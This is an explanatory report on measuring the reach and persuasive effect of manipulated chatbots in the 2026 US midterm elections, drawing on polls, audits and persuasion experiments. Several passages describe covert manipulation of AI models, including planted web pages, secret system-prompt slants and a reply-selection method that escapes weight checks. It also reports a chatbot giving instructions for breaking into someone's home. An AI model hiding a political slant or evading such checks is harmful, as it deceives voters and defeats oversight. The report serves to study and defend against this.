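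Other polls found higher figures, partly because they asked what voters planned to do. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how they would learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15 percent were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, compared with only 9 percent of those who had not decided which party to support for Congress. The people a manipulated chatbot reaches may therefore include relatively few undecided voters.

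Asking about politics in general gives a much larger number. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent may do so at least occasionally. That 44 percent is the better starting point for estimating the reach of a planted claim about a war or a political party, because people might ask about these topics without thinking of the election.

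*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5 and 18 percent of queries in two collections of chat logs were political. One collection came from Grok and the other from ChatGPT users who had donated their conversations. In most of the political queries, people asked for facts, not advice on how to vote. The percentages don't measure how many people asked about politics, because one person can ask hundreds of questions.

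### A low and a high estimate

Suppose someone plants an accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas, where about 9 percent of American adults live. If Texans use chatbots at the national rate, about 1.9 million of them asked one about the elections. If 65 percent of them asked about candidates' lives and careers, that is 1.3 million people, or about 6 percent of all the Americans who asked a chatbot about the elections.

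Both estimates use assumed shares of the national total, not measured ones. The high estimate assumes that 5 percent asked something related to the accusation, which would be most of those 1.3 million Texans. The low estimate assumes 0.1 percent, or about one in sixty of those Texans.

The low estimate assumes that 5 percent of answers repeat the claim, the rate Alyukov and colleagues found. The high estimate uses NewsGuard's rate of 33.55 percent, which is probably too high for ordinary voters because it includes answers to hostile prompts.

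| Term | Low | High | High divided by low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask any chatbot about the election | 19.4 million | 23.8 million | 1.2 | Pew survey |
| Share whose question touches the claim | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | Assumption |
| Probability that the answer repeats it | 5% | 33.55% | 6.7 | Audits |
| People reached | About 1,000 | About 400,000 | About 400 | The three terms multiplied |

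The middle term accounts for about 65 percent of the spread between the low and high estimates, the repetition rate for 32 percent and the survey for 3 percent. These shares are based on the logarithm of each term's high-to-low ratio, because the terms multiply. Even if a perfect audit settled the repetition rate, the high estimate would still be about 60 times the low one. Replacing Pew's 8 percent with Verasight's 44 percent would multiply both estimates by 5.5, a large change but much smaller than the middle term's fiftyfold range.

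Another reason the high estimate probably overstates the danger is that journalists have usually already checked the claims many people ask about, so chatbots are less likely to repeat them. The exception is a scandal in its first day or two, like the false accusation against James Talarico.

The result also depends on the kind of claim. An average House district has about 50,000 people who asked a chatbot about the elections. Even if everyone there who asked about candidates' lives had touched on a planted accusation, and a third of the answers had repeated it, the accusation would have reached only about 11,000 people. A falsehood about voting procedure could reach more, because 40 percent of the national total, or 8.6 million people, asked about that subject. If 5 percent of them got an answer that repeated the falsehood, it would reach 430,000 people. Voting rules differ between states,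 though, so few falsehoods would fit all of their questions.

These estimates cover all chatbots together, which makes sense for a planted web page that any of them might find. If someone changes the system prompt of one product that handles a tenth of election questions, the range falls to between 100 and 40,000 people. A fault that lasts one day of a 60-day campaign would reach about a sixtieth as many people as one that lasts the whole campaign, or more if it comes just before the vote.

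Someone who asks several times has more chances to receive the claim. If the answers were independent, the chance of getting it at least once in k questions would be:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

where r is the repetition rate. With five questions, that is 23 percent when r is 5 percent and 87 percent when r is 33.55 percent. In practice the increase would be smaller, because chatbots often give the same person much the same answer again.

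### What the formula leaves out

AI summaries in search results are the largest omission, because people see them without asking for them. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of voters said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. One in five voters in that survey planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary.

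That would be about 40 percent, five times Pew's figure for chatbots. If that share held for all adults and the other inputs stayed the same, the high estimate would rise from 400,000 to about 2 million. But the other inputs might change too. Google does not show a summary for every search, and Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that the language of an election question affected whether one appeared. The estimate would also need a separate repetition rate for summaries, because NPR and NewsGuard found that summaries failed more often than chatbots.

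The same problem applies to breaking news. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* describes a Pew poll in which only 1 percent of respondents turned to chatbots first. Pew noted that people who used search engines instead "still might see AI-generated summaries".

The formula also leaves out people who read somebody else's answer. One widely shared Grok reply or chatbot screenshot could have more readers than thousands of private answers. The investigator should estimate these readers separately, as for any other post. Some of them may also have asked a chatbot, so adding the two estimates could count them twice.

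Some recipients will check the claim elsewhere and may reject it within minutes, but they still count as reached. Many users already distrust AI. In the Change Research poll, 36 percent thought candidates' own information was more accurate than AI answers, and 14 percent thought the reverse. But people who distrust AI don't necessarily check its answers. The 71 percent of Pew's respondents who used a chatbot to check something had already encountered the claim they were asking about, so a bad answer would have confirmed a falsehood rather than introduced it.

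### Why views are not people

Platforms publish impression and view counts for posts, but neither is a count of people. An impression is one display of a post on a screen. A view can mean the same thing or, on some platforms, that a video played for a few seconds. Someone who sees a post on a phone and again on a laptop can add two views.

Automated accounts and programs that load pages add more. Operators sometimes buy such traffic to make a post look popular. A rough correction is:

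people = views × (1 − automated share) ÷ average views per person

Suppose, using invented figures, that a video about a Senate candidate has a million views, 20 percent of them are automated, and each real viewer watches twice. Then 400,000 people saw it. If 9 percent of them live in the state holding the election, the video reached 36,000 people there, some of whom are too young to vote or are not citizens.

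Adding up the views of several posts creates another error, because the same people may follow several of the accounts that posted them. If two posts each reach 100,000 people, together they reach anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000. Overlap is especially likely when an influence operation runs many similar accounts, because it often has them share one another's posts.

Follower counts can overstate or understate how many people saw a post. Some followers are fake or inactive, and platforms do not show every post to every follower. One of the Rybar posts had far fewer views than its account had followers. But when a platform recommends a post to non-followers, it can reach far more people than follow the account.

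The number of articles published is the weakest measure of reach, since the Pravda network has millions of pages that are barely read. Counts of how often a claim appears are only a little better. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) describes NewsGuard's tracker of the midterms, which by October 26 had found 432 appearances of 32 false claims on 12 platforms. It also listed 24 segments on national cable news. A cable segment may have hundreds of thousands of viewers, while an obscure account may have none, so the total cannot be converted into an audience size. X accounted for 57 percent of the confirmed instances, perhaps partly because public posts there are easy to search. The tracker also does not establish that AI produced all the claims.

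Even when viewers are real people, many may be unable to vote in the election. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, after looking at one mayoral campaign, that AI-generated videos spread mainly among online influencers who already support the candidate. That can raise money and attract followers nationally, but most of those people cannot vote in the city. The article presents this as speculation. If the platform supplied viewers' locations, an investigator could test it by checking how many viewers were in the constituency.

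### Elections in 2024 and 2025

Most assessments after the 2024 elections found little sign that AI had deceived voters on a large scale, although many experts had warned beforehand that it would. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence of AI affecting that year's European elections. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reached a similar conclusion about the US vote.

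Researchers had very incomplete data for these judgements. According to *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, published by Brookings, Brookings' own database of election-related AI content and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the US presidential election. A team at Purdue University had just under 500, some from as early as 2017. Brookings wrote that even the Purdue collection was nowhere near representative of what people had posted. Collections like these can show that a type of content existed, but not how much of it there was or how many people saw it.

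Much of the known material also came openly from political parties. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, became president soon afterwards. This does not show that the video won any votes, and nobody manipulated a chatbot to make it.

The evidence for 2025 comes mainly from individual operations, such as those aimed at voters in Germany and Moldova. Investigators counted websites, followers and reactions, but these counts cannot be added up to show how many voters were reached.

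### The 2026 midterms

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering a major chatbot's weights, training data or system prompt to influence the vote on November 3, 2026. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the planted accusation against Talarico, but Google and Microsoft have not published how many users received it. Talarico's case is similar to the Texas example above, so even the high estimate would be in the hundreds of thousands, unless search summaries spread the accusation much further.

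Researchers learned more about the quality of chatbots' answers than about their audience. Greene found that answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots on election conspiracy theories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against such theories in the centre's tests, which ran from February to August. However, most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

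These results suggest that AI models repeat famous falsehoods, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged, much less often than NewsGuard found. They are much weaker evidence of how often models would repeat a new accusation against a little-known candidate. They also can't be used to estimate how many voters received false answers, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked each question.

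The audit of Latvia's parliamentary election has the same limit.

American campaigns are now trying to influence chatbots' answers. Xinhua reports that the progressive group Run for Something launched CampSight, a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. The conservative Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on the sources models cite. A campaign would be manipulating a model if it secretly set up fake local news sites for chatbots to cite, but not if it put accurate information on its own website under its own name. CampSight's records could help investigators because they should show a chatbot's answers about a candidate from before a suspicious change.

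### Deepfake advertisements

The deepfakes that drew the most attention in the 2026 midterms were campaign advertisements, which people made with working AI models, not manipulated ones. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-generated advertisements by September 4. By mid-October, there were 220, and spending on them had reached more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the total after the election and attributes 90 percent of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

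The researchers think their October count was almost certainly too low, because AI can be hard to detect. But the count also includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, so not all of them are deepfakes. One clearly fake advertisement showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

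Many viewers weren't told that the campaign videos they saw were made with AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this on a patchwork of state laws.

Spending on AI advertisements is large, but it is a small part of all election advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts all advertising in Senate races at $463 million for just the two weeks to October 11, more than three times what AI advertisements in all races had cost by then.

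Spending doesn't show how many people were reached either. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $20 per thousand impressions, $187 million would buy about 9.4 billion impressions, or 35 for every adult in the country. Voters in contested states must have seen the same advertisements repeatedly, while people elsewhere saw few or none.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates and won the Texas Senate race. His win does not show how many Texans saw the deepfakes, because they could have reached most of the state and narrowed his margin without costing him the race.

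Counting how many people watched a deepfake leaves out some possible harm. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main danger is dishonest politicians dismissing real footage as fake, rather than people believing fakes. Such dismissals could lead voters to doubt a genuine recording even if they have never watched a deepfake.

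### When finding nothing means something

The lack of a confirmed manipulated chatbot in the midterms is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have found one. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance beforehand that someone had manipulated a major chatbot. If investigators would have caught it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If they would have caught it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. (Both detection rates are invented.) The calculation is:

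P(manipulated | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance beforehand and d is the probability of detection.

d may have fallen before the midterms. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how the FBI closed a task force on foreign influence operations and the State Department closed another centre. The national intelligence office scaled back its own centre for tracking foreign disinformation campaigns. The US cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The Brennan Center opposes these cuts, but the closures are easy to check.

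Outside researchers could not fully replace those teams. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed six social media platforms and found that researchers have little or no access to the platforms' AI systems and that US law does not require companies to provide it. However many questions researchers ask a chatbot, they will miss a manipulation that appears only for users in one state or only for a few hours.

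If an audit never finds a chatbot repeating a particular claim, that can be real evidence that the chatbot rarely or never does so. If researchers ask about an accusation 500 times, in varied wordings and from accounts in the relevant state, and the chatbot never repeats it, the true repetition rate for those questions is probably below about 0.6 percent. This result would not show how the chatbot handles other claims or what it told people the week before.

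### The data that would settle it

A company could measure the two most uncertain terms together from its own records, without publishing anyone's conversations. It would take a random sample of election conversations and count how many included an answer with the planted claim. If 10 of 20,000 did, the 95 percent range for the true share would be 0.024 to 0.092 percent. If each of the 21.6 million people in Pew's estimate had one such conversation, between 5,000 and 20,000 of them would have received the claim, which is a fourfold range instead of a four-hundredfold one.

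The company would need to search for paraphrases of the claim as well as its exact words, and have people check the results. It should count both answers and distinct users, broken down by day and state. For each false answer, it should keep the system prompt, the model version and the retrieved pages, so that it can also tell whether the claim came from an edit or a web source.

Google would have to do the same for AI summaries and record how many people had one on their screen. Without that figure, an investigator could miss most of the audience even after measuring every chatbot accurately. Platforms would need to publish how many distinct accounts saw each post, excluding known automated accounts and grouping the rest by state.

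Companies delete old logs, so an investigator who suspects manipulation should immediately ask them to preserve those from the relevant weeks. An independent auditor should draw the sample and check the coding, because a company whose chatbot spread a falsehood has a strong interest in a low estimate.

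## Judging whether exposure changed beliefs or votes

To find out how many people changed their minds because of a planted claim, an investigator would need to know what the same people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it with experiments.

### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers first ask participants for their views, then divide them at random into two groups. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy, and the control group talks with one about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone answers the same questions again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

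Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 56 on a 100-point scale in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect is 4 points, because support would have risen by 2 points without the treatment. If the groups are 1 point apart a month later, a quarter of the effect has lasted.

An average shift of 4 points on an attitude scale does not show how many votes changed, because it could mean that many people feel slightly warmer towards a candidate they will still vote against.

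Measuring votes takes very large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d in the share of each group that supports a candidate, researchers need roughly this many people per group:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the candidate's normal share of the vote. In an evenly split race, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point requires an n of about 39,000. Asking participants about their views beforehand reduces the number needed, but most experiments are still too small to detect a change in votes that small.

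In a real election, nobody assigns exposure at random. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate's scandal may already dislike the candidate, so their votes would not show whether the answer influenced them. An abrupt change to the chatbot, such as an edit to its system prompt, allows a better comparison, because people who asked about the candidate shortly before and shortly after it should be fairly similar. The operator could survey both groups, but would have to rely on what people say about how they voted, because the ballot is secret.

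### What the 2025 experiments found

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. In the Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all conditions, they moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect.

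In the British sample, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British sample was larger and so better suited to detecting a difference of this size.

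In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the promoted candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

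The models had more influence on people who opposed their candidate than on existing supporters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit effect. American voters had probably made up their minds more firmly about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics.

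A more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured behaviour as well as opinions. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children. A donation is stronger evidence than a survey answer, although giving to a popular charity is easier for most people than switching parties.

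### Making a model more persuasive

Someone who controls a chatbot can instruct it to persuade, train it to persuade, or use a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested all three methods and had an AI model check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. They validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
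|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 points | −16 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, which could be chance | +4.9 points |
| OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

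Telling models to use facts made conversations 27 percent more persuasive than giving them a basic instruction to persuade. Choosing among replies raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 in the version of the study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

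The reply-choosing method uses a separate model to score replies and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, so a fingerprint check on the weights would not reveal it. The change to GPT-4o shows that a routine update can make a model more persuasive and less accurate, even if nobody intended to influence politics.

Combining the most effective settings would produce an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A model with those settings made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. Participants therefore received about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation with the most effective settings, compared with about 0.9 across all conditions.

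Persuasion seems to depend more on the number of claims a chatbot makes than on whether they are false. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An audit for falsehoods could therefore miss a chatbot that persuades people with many true but one-sided facts.

Participants in these experiments knew they were talking with an AI, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the Nature study also knew it would try to persuade them. With a manipulated model, that purpose is hidden. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is closer to this situation, because participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. They tended to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the model's slant, according to *Beyond Western Politics* (2025).

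A model can shift people's political leanings even if nobody has deliberately slanted it. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested three unaltered models, which favoured Joe Biden in conversations about the 2024 race. After five exchanges, participants leaned more towards Biden than before.

### A hidden slant in everyday use

The best evidence about secretly altered chatbots comes from a field experiment published on November 25, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. One version had a system prompt telling it to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular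 government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on basic income, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95 percent range for the hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its effect on a vote could be zero.

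The hidden chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in only 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent of users never saw a mention.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the small effect. Being assigned to the hidden version raised the share of participants who received at least one slanted conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually received the slant:

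0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067, or 0.068 before rounding the inputs

That is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. Since chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, a manipulator who keeps the slant short enough to escape notice loses much of its persuasive effect.

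Timing makes the contrast look larger than it is. Participants answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. If 40 percent of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the British experiment, the effect would fall to about 0.14, roughly four times the hidden effect instead of ten.

Some users noticed the restrained slant. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not trust it measurably less or send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment.

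Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election because people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. But they did not train their model for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The experiment also did not test planted scandals, which differ from policy arguments. Hearing only once that a candidate committed a crime might be enough to sway a voter.

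### Propaganda from a real operation

Most evidence from actual propagandists concerns their output. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, and some articles contained parts of the instructions to the model, such as a request to portray Democrats negatively.

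Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before the change, and the articles covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

Researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Articles from both periods increased readers' agreement with their main argument. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. AI therefore let the operators publish more without making each article noticeably less convincing.

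The survey does not show that DC Weekly changed American opinion, because the researchers recruited the readers. In one documented success, tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the site's invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But the site mainly used AI to rewrite the ordinary news that made it look genuine, so the story's spread is weak evidence of the AI-written text's effect.

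Campaigns have also begun using chatbots openly to contact voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes an AI assistant that texted 1.1 million people to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Thousands chatted with it, and Taylor won easily. The result cannot show whether the assistant changed any votes, because nobody compared the people it texted with similar voters who received no texts.

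### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Experiments pay participants for their attention, but most voters who receive a political text ignore it. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner in an AI texting company said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Hidden persuasion through a general chatbot faces a similar limit, because few conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

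*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how convincing a message is and too little on how many people see it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, which would make lasting changes in public opinion difficult even with widespread AI use.

Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages, whereas a participant in an experiment usually hears one. Someone who gets a slanted answer may later see a debate and talk to a neighbour. Some of the answer's effect will have faded by election day, and many voters are so loyal to a party that even a shift in attitude doesn't change their vote. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

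One reason to take the risk seriously is that a very small effect could be enough to decide a close race. Repeated exposure might also make up for the weakness of individual messages. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the 2025 experiments probably understate the danger, because people use AI continuously. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce growing shifts in voting preferences.

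The eight-week experiment gives little support to that argument. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for basic income received 2.4 times as many slanted conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Small cumulative effects could still exist. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video can last up to a week, but calculated that a reliable test of build-up would need an unrealistically large number of participants.

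Trust in a seemingly neutral assistant is a better reason for concern, because users of a manipulated model get no warning that it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Among participants who got no warning, 34.4 percent fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent of those strongly warned that the chatbot was politically biased.

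Waldron describes contrary evidence, in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert had written them. This suggests that the content of the arguments persuades people more than any special faith in machines does. Both explanations can be true, since a reader may need to consider a source fair before weighing its arguments.

### Comparing votes moved with the margin

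An investigator can combine an estimate of how many people a manipulation reached with the effect measured in an experiment to judge whether it could plausibly have decided a race. The calculation below covers two cases in Texas. The first is the earlier example of a planted accusation against a Senate candidate, which reached an estimated 1,000 to 400,000 people. The second is a secret change to one chatbot that handles a tenth of the state's election questions, and the calculation assumes that all 190,000 users who ask it about the election get slanted answers.

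change in margin = people reached × share who vote × share who support the target × share who switch × 2

The formula includes a 2 because each switch takes a vote from the targeted candidate and gives one to the rival. Only the targeted candidate's supporters can switch away, so the formula leaves out voters who already opposed that candidate.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000, 190,000 or 400,000 | Estimates that rest on assumed shares of chatbot users |
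| Share of them who vote in the race | 60% | Assumption |
| Share of those voters who support the target | 50% | Assumption |
| Share of those supporters who switch | 2% | The 1-point shift in the eight-week experiment, divided by 0.51; assumes it applies to candidates |
| | 4% | Changed voting intentions in the US experiment; assumes every change was a switch to the rival |
| | 10% | The same for Canada and Poland |
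| Total votes cast | 8 million | Assumption |
| Margin in a close race | 0.2 points, or 16,000 votes | Assumption |
| Margin in an ordinary race | 10 points, or 800,000 votes | Assumption |

The 4 and 10 percent figures come from David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports his estimate that 4 percent of respondents in the United States and 10 percent in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention. Both figures are high as estimates of changed votes, because some of these respondents might have changed their minds anyway, and much of the effect would fade if the conversation took place a month before the vote.

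| People reached | 2% switch | 4% switch | 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 votes | 24 votes | 60 votes |
| 190,000 | 2,280 votes | 4,560 votes | 11,400 votes |
| 400,000 | 4,800 votes | 9,600 votes | 24,000 votes |

The manipulation changes the result of the close race only when both reach and the switching rate are at their highest. If it reaches 400,000 people, about 6.7 percent of the target's supporters among them would have to switch to change that result. In the ordinary race, the manipulation fails even if all of those supporters switch, because that would change the margin by only 240,000 votes.

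Much weaker manipulation could change the result of a race decided by a few hundred votes, but so could many other things, and an investigator could hardly single out one cause. The calculation can show that a manipulation was too small to matter, but not that it decided a race, because the switching rates come from people in experiments rather than from the voters who received the answers.

### Harm to the people targeted

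A toxic or false answer can hurt its target without changing any votes. Grok's description of how to break into Will Stancil's home and assault him was a threat regardless of how many undecided voters read it. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a smear campaign in which social media accounts posted a video falsely accusing a woman of appearing in pornography. Hundreds of comments in English and Urdu followed, apparently written by AI to make the video look popular.

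These cases are good evidence that such attacks happen, but poor evidence of their consequences, because neither includes any measurement of what the target suffered or gave up. An investigator could ask targets whether they had received threats, paid for security, cancelled public events or considered leaving politics, and compare them with similar people who had not been attacked. Counting toxic answers cannot replace that work, because one answer containing a home address may do more harm than many insults.

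### Confusion about how to vote

Researchers have documented chatbots' wrong answers about voting much better than the consequences of those answers. Repeated tests in 2026 found errors in chatbots' voting information, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) still reported such errors the day before the midterms. No study described here counted voters who missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a chatbot.

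The number of votes a falsehood might prevent is easier to calculate than its effect on opinion. Suppose a planted falsehood about voting procedure reached 430,000 people across the country, and an assumed 1 percent of them, or 4,300 people, were unable to vote as a result. If 55 percent of those 4,300 supported one party and the rest supported the other, the first party would lose a net 430 votes, spread over many races. This would probably not change the result of any race, but it would still harm the people who couldn't vote.

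American voter files record whether a person voted, so turnout is easier to study than vote choice. Hoodline's *Secret 2016 Web Ads May Have Tanked Wisconsin Turnout, Study Says* (2026) describes researchers who linked records of exposure to racially targeted online ads with individual voter files and concluded that the ads probably discouraged thousands of nonwhite voters in 2016. The ads did not involve AI, and people who saw them may have differed in other ways from people who did not. Still, an investigator could use the same method with a chatbot's logs if the operator agreed and protected users' privacy.

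### Lower trust in true information

A manipulated chatbot could also make people doubt accurate answers, especially once they learn of the manipulation. The experiment on perceived bias supports this concern fairly directly. Its chatbot argued for the consensus among economists and had instructions not to deceive, but the warning about bias made people less willing to give up a misconception. An operator that announces a manipulation should say which answers it affected and when, since a vague warning might lead users to reject correct information about voting too.

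The experiment measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, so it cannot show whether a scandal would reduce trust for months or also reduce trust in newspapers and election officials. The slanted chatbot in the eight-week field experiment did not measurably reduce trust in the service, but the researchers did not publicly reveal the slant while people were using the chatbot.

Lost trust may also be hard to restore. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a randomised field experiment in Texas during the 2024 election. A public information campaign did not raise conservative voters' general confidence in elections, although similar messages had worked well in survey experiments.
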